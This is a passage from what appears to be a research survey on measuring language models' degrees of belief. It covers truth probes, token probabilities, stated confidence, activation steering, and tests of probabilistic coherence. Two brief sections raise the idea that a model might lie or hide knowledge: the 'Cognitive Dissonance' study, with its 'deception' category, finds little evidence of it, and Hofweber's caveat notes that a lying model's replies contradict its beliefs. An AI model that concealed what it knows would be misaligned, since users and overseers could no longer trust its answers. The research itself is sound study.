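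The wording of the prompt also affects a probe's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes for Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. They take this as evidence against the probes, since the instruction doesn't change which answers are true.

Another explanation is that the instruction changed the model's judgement. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can treat anything in its prompt as evidence, and that economists have raised the same possibility about people who answer differently when a question is reworded. Two prompts produce two activations, so a probe could correctly give a different credence for each. This explanation doesn't apply when two probes give different scores for the same activation. Researchers can tell whether the model's judgement or only the probe's reading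 has changed by testing whether one hidden state explains the model's behaviour across many prompts.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead change which statements are labelled "true". At first only true statements get that label, and then some statements that are neither true nor false get it too. Keeping the layer fixed, they count the statements that were classified as true under the original labels but not under the new ones. They call these "epistemic retractions", and they find that beliefs are more stable where the material is familiar. But when the classification comes from a probe, new labels can move the probe's boundary without changing the statement's activation, so a retraction needn't involve any change in the language model.

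Activations can also vary while a model's answers stay the same. The benchmark in *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) uses 76,766 queries about 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, or about 17 for each, to measure how stable the internal states behind correct answers are. If these states vary a lot, a probe could give each query a different score even though the model answers all of them correctly.

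### Choosing between readings or combining them

One way to choose between conflicting readings is to prefer the one whose direction most affects the model's behaviour, in line with Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard. Marks and Tegmark steered two Llama 2 models. This test favours the difference-of-means direction over the logistic regression direction in the smaller model, but hardly distinguishes them in the larger one.

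Researchers could also use this approach to test whether a probe tracks truth or something else, such as popular opinion. Suppose a model represents both whether goldfish have short memories and whether most people think they do. Editing the first representation should change the model's advice on designing an aquarium but not its forecast of an opinion poll about goldfish, and editing the second should do the reverse. This would identify the right direction but not its scale, since doubling all of a probe's weights leaves its direction the same. To set the scale, researchers would also have to vary the stakes.

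Probes at different layers might give different scores because the layers are stages of one calculation. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model may evaluate "A and B" by first evaluating A, then B, and then combining the results. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers when sentences are more complex. A low score at an early layer would then reflect an unfinished calculation. But researchers can't just use the last layer, because probes are often less accurate there than in the middle of the model. They would need to know at which layer the model finishes evaluating each kind of sentence.

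If the readings are instead noisy measurements of one credence, averaging them should help. Suppose each of $k$ scores has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the average's error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging probe scores across layers reduces error less if the layers' errors are correlated. They probably are, because each layer adds to the same residual stream and the probes share training labels. When the error at each of 16 layers has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging reduces it to 0.025 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.073 if their pairwise correlation is 0.5. Averaging also won't recover the model's overconfidence if every probe corrects for it.

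An average of several scores also depends on the scale. Hess and Levine derive two ways to combine estimates of one event, by averaging either the probabilities or the log-odds. For scores of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.5, averaging the probabilities gives 0.66 and averaging the log-odds gives 0.82. If a mistake loses three points, the model should stay silent at 0.66 but answer at 0.82. The choice of scale can therefore matter when researchers combine several probes, even if it made no difference for a single one.

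Training a new probe on the combined scores avoids having to choose in advance how to average them. Liu and colleagues did something similar with activations. They trained a preliminary probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads (the units that carry out attention steps) in a Llama 2 model, then joined the outputs of the heads whose probes were most accurate into one input for a final probe. With this method and more varied training data, they reached about 70% accuracy on new tasks. But they trained the final probe on truth labels, so its score is still an observer's estimate.

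### A bundle of heuristics

Hess and Levine offer a different explanation for disagreement between layers. They suggest that a model's beliefs, if it has any, come from a bundle of heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that the probe at each layer detects one of them. For example, one heuristic might respond to names that often occur together and another to a memorised fact about a company's headquarters.

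Hess and Levine propose training a probe at every layer and running each one on several wordings of a statement and its negation. With ten layers and five wordings of each, this gives 100 scores. They then find the coherent set of probabilities closest to these scores and use the remaining distance as a measure of incoherence. Suppose three layers all score the same statement 0.5. A credence of 0.5 fits perfectly, so the incoherence is zero and the model is undecided. If the scores are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the closest credence is still 0.5, but the incoherence, measured as the sum of squared distances, is 0.405. Hess and Levine think that in cases like this the model may have no belief about the statement.

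To test whether the layers contain conflicting heuristics or stages of one process, researchers could edit the truth signal at an early layer while holding the signals at later layers fixed. If the layers are stages, the edit should not affect the output. If they contain separate heuristics, it still could. The residual stream allows either result, because what an early layer adds remains available to all later ones.

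The bundle view allows a model to have credences in some statements and not in others. For example, it might have a credence that Paris is the capital of France, on which all its heuristics agree, but none in a negated claim about an obscure company. This fits the pattern that Levinstein and Herrmann found across layers, but a simpler explanation is that the probes missed the right heuristics. Hess and Levine acknowledge that high incoherence may mean only this. Haller and colleagues found that probes trained on negated statements can classify them well, so the disagreement about companies may have come from the probes' training rather than from a conflict in the model. Before researchers conclude that a model has no single credence in a statement, they should check that each probe works on statements of that kind and that the signals it detects affect what the model does.

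## Agreement with token probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without a probe, either by measuring how likely it is to answer "Yes" when asked whether a statement is true or by asking it how sure it is. If the model has a single degree of belief in the statement, both numbers should agree with a good probe's score, but often they don't.

### From token probabilities to credences

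Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence in a proposition $p$ by its replies to the question "Is it the case that $p$?" They add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, such as "Yes", "Sure" or "I couldn't agree more", and do the same for all replies that dissent. The credence is then

$$\mathrm{cr}(p)=\frac{\text{assent}}{\text{assent}+\text{dissent}}$$

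Suppose a model gives these probabilities when the question is whether Tashkent is in Uzbekistan.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.54 |
| Other ways of assenting | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| Other ways of dissenting | 0.01 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

The probabilities of the assenting replies add up to 0.64 and those of the dissenting replies to 0.16, so the credence is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. The sum for assent alone would be too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question. Counting only "Yes" and "No" gives 0.54 / 0.69 = 0.78, which Hofweber and colleagues consider a good enough approximation for practical purposes.

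Keeling and Street reject this ratio because of replies like "Probably". A researcher can reasonably ignore a reply such as "triangle", which has nothing to do with Tashkent, but "Probably" expresses an attitude to the statement. Counting it as assent would raise the credence to 0.76 / 0.92 = 0.83, which doesn't seem right either, since someone who says "probably" isn't sure. The word itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine that with the probability of 0.12 that the model assigns to the word.

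Hofweber and colleagues have a reason to leave such replies out. They treat "I am quite sure that $p$" as an assertion of $p$ plus a comment on the speaker's own state, so that they can ask whether the comment matches the model's credence. This separation works for "I am quite sure" but not for "Probably", which contains no plain assertion.

Keeling and Street also object that the probabilities change with the wording. "Is it true that Tashkent is in Uzbekistan?" means the same as the question above but may get a different ratio, and nothing justifies preferring one question to the other. Truth probes have a similar problem because rewording a statement changes its activation.

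Training can also change what a token probability means. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that different training stages and uses of a model call for different, possibly conflicting, output probabilities. For a model that only predicts text, the probability of "Yes" should match how often "Yes" comes next in similar texts. Suppose instead that training rewards right answers, and the model's credence that the answer is "Yes" is 0.8. By that credence, always saying "Yes" has an expected accuracy of 80%, while saying "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" otherwise has an expected accuracy of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Training therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1, even if the credence stays at 0.8. Wagner and Abend recommend that models state probabilities explicitly instead.

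Hofweber and colleagues limit their definition in two ways. They doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs, because its internal states need only predict the text well, whether or not they are true. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change this. The definition also covers only what they call revealed belief. If a model has learned to lie, its replies go against its beliefs, and the ratio gives the wrong credence.

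### When probes and outputs disagree

Researchers found that probes were more accurate than models' own answers, and an early explanation was that the models were lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this explanation on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. In their opening example, a model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, while a probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct.

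They distinguished three kinds of disagreement by how much probability the probe and the output each gave to the right answer.

| Kind of disagreement | Probe | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | unsure (⅓ to ⅔) | confidently wrong (below ⅓) |
| "Deception" | confidently right (above ⅔) | confidently wrong (below ⅓) |
| Heterogeneity | confidently right on some questions, unsure on others | unsure where the probe is right, and confidently right where it is unsure |

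They used the quotation marks because they didn't claim that the models intended to deceive anyone. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). The accuracies are for GPT-J.

| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Linear probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

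Most disagreements between the probe and the output were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the two rarely contradicted each other with high confidence, and the output was right where the probe was wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset.

The CREAK result is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because GPT-J's outputs on that dataset were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format for each experiment and thought a better one could change the results, especially on CREAK. The comparison also favoured the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples and the models were given none. When GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on correct answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe on SciQ (by 6.9 percentage points) and CREAK (by 4.0),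 but less accurate on BoolQ (by 1.7).

Liu and colleagues concluded that the probes' advantage came largely from better calibration on uncertain answers, as the observer argument predicts, since training a probe on truth labels corrects for the model's overconfidence. The weighted average beat the probe in four of six cases, so the outputs contained some information that the probes did not capture.

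### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Stated confidence avoids the problem of turning words into propositions, because a model that says "I'm 80% sure that Tashkent is in Uzbekistan" gives a number for the proposition itself. But the model learned to talk this way from text in which people describe their own confidence. Well-calibrated people say they are sure of the capital of France and less sure of the capital of Burkina Faso. A model could learn which questions go with which expressions of confidence without assessing its own chance of being right. Its statements would be well calibrated if it made mistakes on the same questions as those people. Researchers could test for imitation by asking questions that people find easy but the model often gets wrong, since a model that imitates people would be overconfident on them.

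There is some evidence that stated confidence is partly imitation. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces the stated confidence of 11 open models to their training data. It compares the influence of examples about the question's subject with that of examples that merely contain expressions of confidence, and suggests that some models learn to mimic the language of certainty.

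Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the fine-tuned version used much more hesitant language. A language model rated its decisiveness at 0.46 on average, compared with 0.80 for the original. But a measure of confidence computed from hidden states and token probabilities was slightly higher for the fine-tuned version (0.89) than for the original (0.84). The fine-tuned version seems to have picked up DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style without becoming less confident.

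Stated confidence can also be far too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. But the size and even direction of such gaps can depend on the method. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the choice of measurement can change whether stated confidence or token probability looks better, even when the answers are the same.

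### How a model produces a confidence rating

A model might compose its stated confidence only when asked, which would fit with that confidence being just a figure of speech. Or it might assess each answer automatically and retrieve the assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model rated its confidence in each answer by choosing from a list of phrases such as "Almost certain".

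The two tokens that mattered most were the newline right after the answer and the colon right before the rating. The newline comes before the request for a rating, and a token's activations are not affected by later tokens, so any assessment at the newline must have been automatic.

Kumaran and colleagues steered the model along directions that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. Steering at the newline changed the model's confidence rating most in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the colon changed it most in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the newline had no effect.

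They then took answers the model had rated highly and replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages from other questions. The model's confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring only the newline's original activation brought back part of the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the colon's activation in late layers brought back nearly all of it. This result is less informative because the model computes its rating directly from that token.

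Kumaran and colleagues copied newline activations between different questions to check whether the newline's activation had restored confidence by restoring information about the answer. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. Copying between questions with similar confidence had no comparable effect.

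They also blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed up to about 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect, possibly because the information also travelled through the many tokens in between.

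This mechanism helps explain why stated confidence and token probabilities disagree. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in the ratings, while activations at the newline explained 38%. Steering the token that produces the first word of the answer didn't affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, instead of reporting how easily it produced the answer. But the ratings were worse than average token log-probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

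These experiments are evidence against the idea that the model invents a rating at the last moment, but they don't rule out imitation, because the automatic assessment could still be of how sure a typical speaker would be. The results partly support truth probes, which researchers usually place at the end of a statement, close to where Gemma stores its assessment of an answer. But probes could also detect correctness at the token after the newline, where steering had no effect, so detecting a signal at a token doesn't show that the model uses that signal there.

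### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compares the two signals in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asks the model only to solve a problem, and a linear probe on the activations predicts how often its answers are right. Another prompt asks the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem, and a second probe predicts the rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and the second explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

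Perpendicular directions can still carry related signals, so the paper also compares sets of ten directions for each quantity. Removing the ten accuracy directions from the activations left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The two signals had little in common, though the most closely matched combinations of directions had a correlation of up to 0.40.

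The relation also depended on the prompt. The paper uses average activations to compute one direction from high to low stated confidence and another from high to low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. The paper attributes this reversal to interference from reasoning. But the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request alone seems to have caused it.

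The paper then uses the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. Before the model answers, the probe estimates the chance that the answer will be correct, and isotonic regression calibrates this estimate. A steering vector moves the stated confidence towards the calibrated estimate, with a different strength for each question. The table gives expected calibration errors on mathematics problems.

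| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Steering reduced the error of stated confidence by a factor of 3 to 11. The paper takes this as evidence that models know how likely they are to be right but fail to express it. The results don't establish this, because the method makes the model repeat the probe's estimate. The improvement shows that the estimate is good and that steering works, but steering would work equally well if the model had never used the information behind that estimate to judge its own chances.

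The steering direction may have little to do with belief. The researchers constructed it by telling the model to be more or less confident, for example by instructing it to assume that it was probably wrong. The direction could therefore represent how confident the model was told to sound.

### Probes on forecasting models

The best case for preferring probes comes from forecasting, where models often state probabilities that can later be checked against outcomes. Sarfati and colleagues studied a forecasting model trained on OpenForesight, a dataset introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). An automated system generated the dataset's questions from daily news reports.

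The probe on this model had less than half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence, but it was no better at ranking the forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758. Its advantage was therefore mainly in the scale of its scores. Forecasts stated at 0.75, for example, came true only 44% of the time, and anyone with the probe's training labels could have corrected the stated numbers too.

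Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence, then recalibrated its stated confidence with isotonic regression. On competition mathematics, the recalibrated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. But the probe was better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative.

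The design of the probe also affected its calibration on the forecasting model. Probes that learned which tokens to weight most heavily ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. Probes based on how features varied together across tokens ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated. Both kinds used the same model's activations, so at least part of the difference in calibration came from the probes.

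In two larger models that Sarfati and colleagues left unchanged, the probes did better at both calibration and ranking.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Some of the reasoning these probes processed already contained the model's answer or a probability. When Sarfati and colleagues left those cases out, GLM-4.5-Air's probe kept an AUROC advantage of 0.110 over the model's stated confidence. The advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash shrank to 0.055, which could be due to chance. GLM-4.5-Air's probe therefore had information that the stated confidence lacked, so recalibrating the stated confidence couldn't fully close the gap.

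Linear probes also outperformed stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had nearly half the calibration error, and their AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher.

### What agreement would prove

Suppose a probe, the token probabilities and the model's stated confidence all give 0.8 for "Tashkent is in Uzbekistan". A shared internal state would explain why methods with different weaknesses agree, but they could also agree just because each tracks the truth. If two measures each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and are otherwise unrelated, we should expect a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between them. A correlation of 0.7 would mean they had something else in common, which could be the model's credence or just the difficulty of the question.

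Agreement between a probe's scores and the model's confidence would be better evidence that the probe measures belief if it held on the model's mistakes. If the model confidently puts Tashkent in Kazakhstan, and a probe trained on correctly labelled statements about other cities gives that false statement a high score, the probe can't be tracking the truth in that case. Agreement is not evidence if researchers produced it by steering one measure towards the other.

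Disagreement between the measures is harder to interpret than agreement. If the probe returns 0.70, the model states a confidence of 0.90, and the token probabilities give 0.98, any of the three could be the model's degree of belief.

| If the credence is | Why the other two numbers might differ |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | The model imitates confident speakers, and training for right answers has raised the token probability. |
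| 0.90 | Truth labels have taught the probe to correct for overconfidence, and training has raised the token probability. |
| 0.98 | The probe corrects for overconfidence, and the model imitates cautious speakers. |

An overconfident model's credence may not be the best-calibrated number, and the most accurate method can vary. In *Not One Belief*, a probe initially ranked Qwen2.5-7B's trivia answers much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.564. After a further turn of conversation involving persuasion, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.729 against the probe's 0.649.

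A language model may also have no single credence. Gani and colleagues suggest this because three measures of internal confidence differed for the same reasoning. Across whole answers, the decisiveness of a model's language had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with how consistently the model repeated its reasoning steps. But these measures could differ even in a model with a single credence. A model may be sure of a conclusion and still have many ways to reach it, which would lower its consistency without lowering its confidence.

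The model's choices at different stakes could help decide between the three numbers. Suppose a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing. If the model answers when a mistake loses four points, 0.70 is too low to be its credence. If it still answers when a mistake loses 19, only 0.98 is high enough. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests whether models' choices to answer or abstain depend on their confidence in this way.

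## Whether probe scores obey the laws of probability

Researchers can also test a proposed measure of a model's credences by checking whether its values for related statements obey the laws of probability. An accurate measure will obey them if the model's credences are coherent. This test doesn't require bets or knowledge of which statements are true.

### Laws that need no labels

Suppose A is "It will rain in Tashkent tomorrow" and B is "It will be windy in Tashkent tomorrow". The table lists the main laws of probability, with example credences that satisfy all of them.

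| Law | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.4, when P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.5 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 0.8 = 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.4 |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.4 = 0.7 × 0.57 |

Two descriptions of the same event must also get the same probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats this as a precondition for the other laws, since otherwise the probabilities are assigned to sentences rather than events. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, because its answers in different roles needn't agree.

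If a model's credences are 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A, and they set the prices of bets that pay $1, then betting on both costs $1.20 and returns exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a set exists if and only if the credences are incoherent, meaning that they violate the laws of probability.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. In the example, the profit is 20 cents on two $1 tickets, or $0.10 per dollar staked. They show that this number is also the distance from the model's original credences to the nearest coherent ones, which here are 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 away from the original.

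The negation law alone is a weak test. A probe that scores everything 0.5 passes it, and so can a probe with the wrong scale. Suppose a model has a credence of 1/3 in each of three possible capitals of a country, and a probe doubles the correct log-odds. Each capital gets a score of 0.2 and its negation gets 0.8, which add up to 1. But the scores for the three capitals add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Unlike accuracy and AUROC, questions with three or more exclusive answers can therefore help researchers choose a scale.

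Rankings of compound statements don't test coherence either. Bao and colleagues also tested their four probes for Llama 3.1 8B on sentences with "and" and "or". All four did better than chance at ranking true compounds above false ones, and on three topics they did better with "and" than with "or". But a probe could rank every true statement above every false one and still give 0.6 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.9 to "A and B".

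### The coherence of stated probabilities

The probabilities that models state in words provide a baseline. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

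$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

People's answers average about zero on the first sum but more than zero on the second, and the models' answers followed the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation of the human pattern is the Bayesian Sampler model. It assumes that a person has a coherent credence $p$, draws $N$ mental samples from it, and combines them with a prior centred on 0.5. If $\beta$ is the strength of the prior, her average report is

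$$\frac{Np+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With eight samples and a prior strength of 1, she reports 0.8*p* + 0.1. The extra 0.1s cancel in the first sum, which adds two reports and subtracts two. The second sum adds two and subtracts one, which leaves 0.1. Her reports can therefore be incoherent even when her credences are coherent. Probe scores could be incoherent for a similar reason, since regularisation also pulls them towards 0.5.

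Newer models differ greatly in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 related events, such as whether a stock's next daily return would fall in a certain range, and put each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit per dollar ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Coherence also depended on the prompt, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold.

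A measure of confidence can also look coherent because it hardly varies. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) introduced a set of tests called CoherenceBench and applied it to three measures of a Qwen reasoning model's confidence: its stated confidence, the probability of "True" when it checked an answer, and the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer.

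The first two measures, stated confidence and the probability of "True", were nearly always close to 1. Stated confidence therefore seemed to obey the law for conjunctions, since 1 × 1 = 1. Its average error on that law was only 0.06, compared with 0.27 for the probability of "True" and 0.26 for the share of attempts. But by the first two measures, the model was also nearly certain of several incompatible answers to the same question. Its total confidence across its different answers should have been 1, but was off by an average of 5.1 for stated confidence and 4.1 for the probability of "True".

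The third measure adds up to 1 by construction, but it failed another test. Matta and colleagues compared the model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after giving it the right answer to the first. They reasoned that the second step can't be harder than the whole question, so confidence shouldn't fall, but it fell on 31% of questions.

This figure probably overstates the incoherence, because a coherent model can fail the test when it is wrong about the first step. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of the country that Nukus is in?" A model that assigns 95% probability to Nukus being in Kazakhstan, and 100% to Astana being Kazakhstan's capital, should answer "Astana" with 95% confidence. If the prompt then states that the country is Uzbekistan, the model might answer "Tashkent" with 90% confidence. This drop in confidence violates no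 law of probability. Chance also matters, because a frequency of 50% over only 16 attempts has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

Incoherence can also come from the way researchers extract a probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items had exactly one of three labels. For example, one sentence could entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked one question about whether it applied and another about whether it didn't, which gave 480 pairs.

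| Measure | Average error in P(A) + P(not A) | Pairs with "no" to both | Pairs with "yes" to both | Sum over the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, first-token probability | 0.293 | 196 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 10 | 47 | 1.03 |

Qwen's token probabilities were too low on average and its stated probabilities were too high, so at least one method must have added errors. Jev's negation errors were smaller than those of either Qwen measure, but still about five times as large as random variation between repeated calls would produce. They averaged 0.018 where Jev was most confident and 0.142 where it was least confident, so a test with only easy questions would have made it look much more coherent. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5 obeyed the negation law almost perfectly.

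### Coherence built in by the method

If a model's stated probabilities are incoherent, its activations might still contain coherent ones. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for them with 1,728 questions about dice. They paired each question, such as how likely a six-sided die is to land on 5, with one about the complementary event, such as the die landing on any other number. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's final-layer activation at the last token of each question. They then trained a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each activation into ten numbers and another rebuilds the activation from them.

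Training alternated between two tasks:

1. Rebuild the activation from its ten numbers.
2. Reverse the sign of the first number, leave the other nine alone, and produce the activation for the complementary question.

The second task encourages the network to use the first number for what distinguishes an event from its complement, and the other nine for what the two questions share, such as how many dice are rolled. Zhu and colleagues treated the first number, $z$, as log-odds, because negation reverses the sign of log-odds. The probabilities of an event and its complement then add up to 1:

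$$\frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}+\frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}}=1$$

Training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's answers. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the log-odds of the true probabilities. The table shows the results on 480 new events.

| Method | Average error in P(A) + P(not A) | Correlation with true probability | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
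| Stated probability | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated probability, divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder without the second task | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The linear probe was almost perfectly coherent and accurate on its training data, with an average negation error of 0.0006. On new events, its average negation error was above 0.5, the average expected from random scores of 0 and 1. The probe had 3,584 weights and only 3,456 training activations, so it could fit the training data exactly whether or not there was a pattern to learn. This failure is weak evidence about probes with more data or stronger regularisation, but it shows that coherence on training data isn't evidence of anything in the model.

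The autoencoder's result is better evidence because its coherence on new events wasn't guaranteed. The equation above applies to $z$ and $-z$, but the network processes the two questions separately and could have given them numbers that aren't opposites. The small error shows that the activations contain a feature that reverses between an event and its complement.

However, the autoencoder was trained to find a feature that reverses between an event and its complement, and such a feature needn't be a probability. A number that was positive for "a 5" and negative for "other than 5" would also reverse. The recovered probabilities correlate with the true ones, which makes that unlikely here, but the model's stated probabilities correlate with the true ones equally well. The recovered and stated probabilities also have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, and the model uses the same activation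 to choose the first token of its answer. The autoencoder may therefore have recovered the answer that the model was about to give, with some of the incoherence removed. The added coherence doesn't show that it found the model's credences, since dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its total removed even more incoherence.

If a probe's scores obey a law of probability, that is evidence about the model only if the method didn't impose the law. Zhu and colleagues imposed the negation law, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1. A stronger test would be whether the recovered probability of rolling "a 5 or a 6" equals the sum of the recovered probabilities for 5 and 6. This would also test their scale, which they set by hand.

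A truth probe's scores can be coherent because of its training labels. If a statement is labelled "true", its negation is labelled "false", so an accurate probe will give the two statements scores near 1 and 0 even if the model's credences are incoherent. A coherence test is therefore most informative on statements that are hard for the probe to classify.

### Graded belief stability

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) report the most extensive coherence test of probe scores. They studied 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They treated the calibrated scores of sAwMIL, the probe with separate outputs for "true", "false" and "neither", as belief probabilities.

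Their main interest is how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed that a belief is stable if it remains sufficiently probable given any proposition the believer doesn't reject. Dies and colleagues turn this into a matter of degree:

$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

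The statements $x$ are all those, other than $P$, that the probe classifies as "true" or "neither". The threshold $t$ is the lowest "true" score among the statements the probe classifies as "true". If $P$'s score stays above $t$ for 880 out of 1,000 statements $x$, its stability is 0.88. The typical average stability was also 0.88 for beliefs about cities, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words.

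To estimate $\Pr(P\mid x)$, they trained a second probe on sentences of the form "Given x, P". Each sentence gets the same label as $P$ if $x$ is labeled "true" or "neither", and the label "neither" if $x$ is labeled "false". The second probe's "true" score is the estimate.

This estimate isn't an ordinary conditional probability, as Dies and colleagues acknowledge. The labels depend only on whether each statement is true, false or neither, so they don't specifically train the probe to track whether $x$ is evidence for $P$. The sentence is also labelled true only when $P$ is, so a coherent estimate can never exceed the "true" score of $P$, whereas an ordinary conditional probability can exceed the probability of $P$. For example, if a model's credence that Tashkent is in Uzbekistan is 0.8, its credence in that statement given that Tashkent is the capital of Uzbekistan should be 1.

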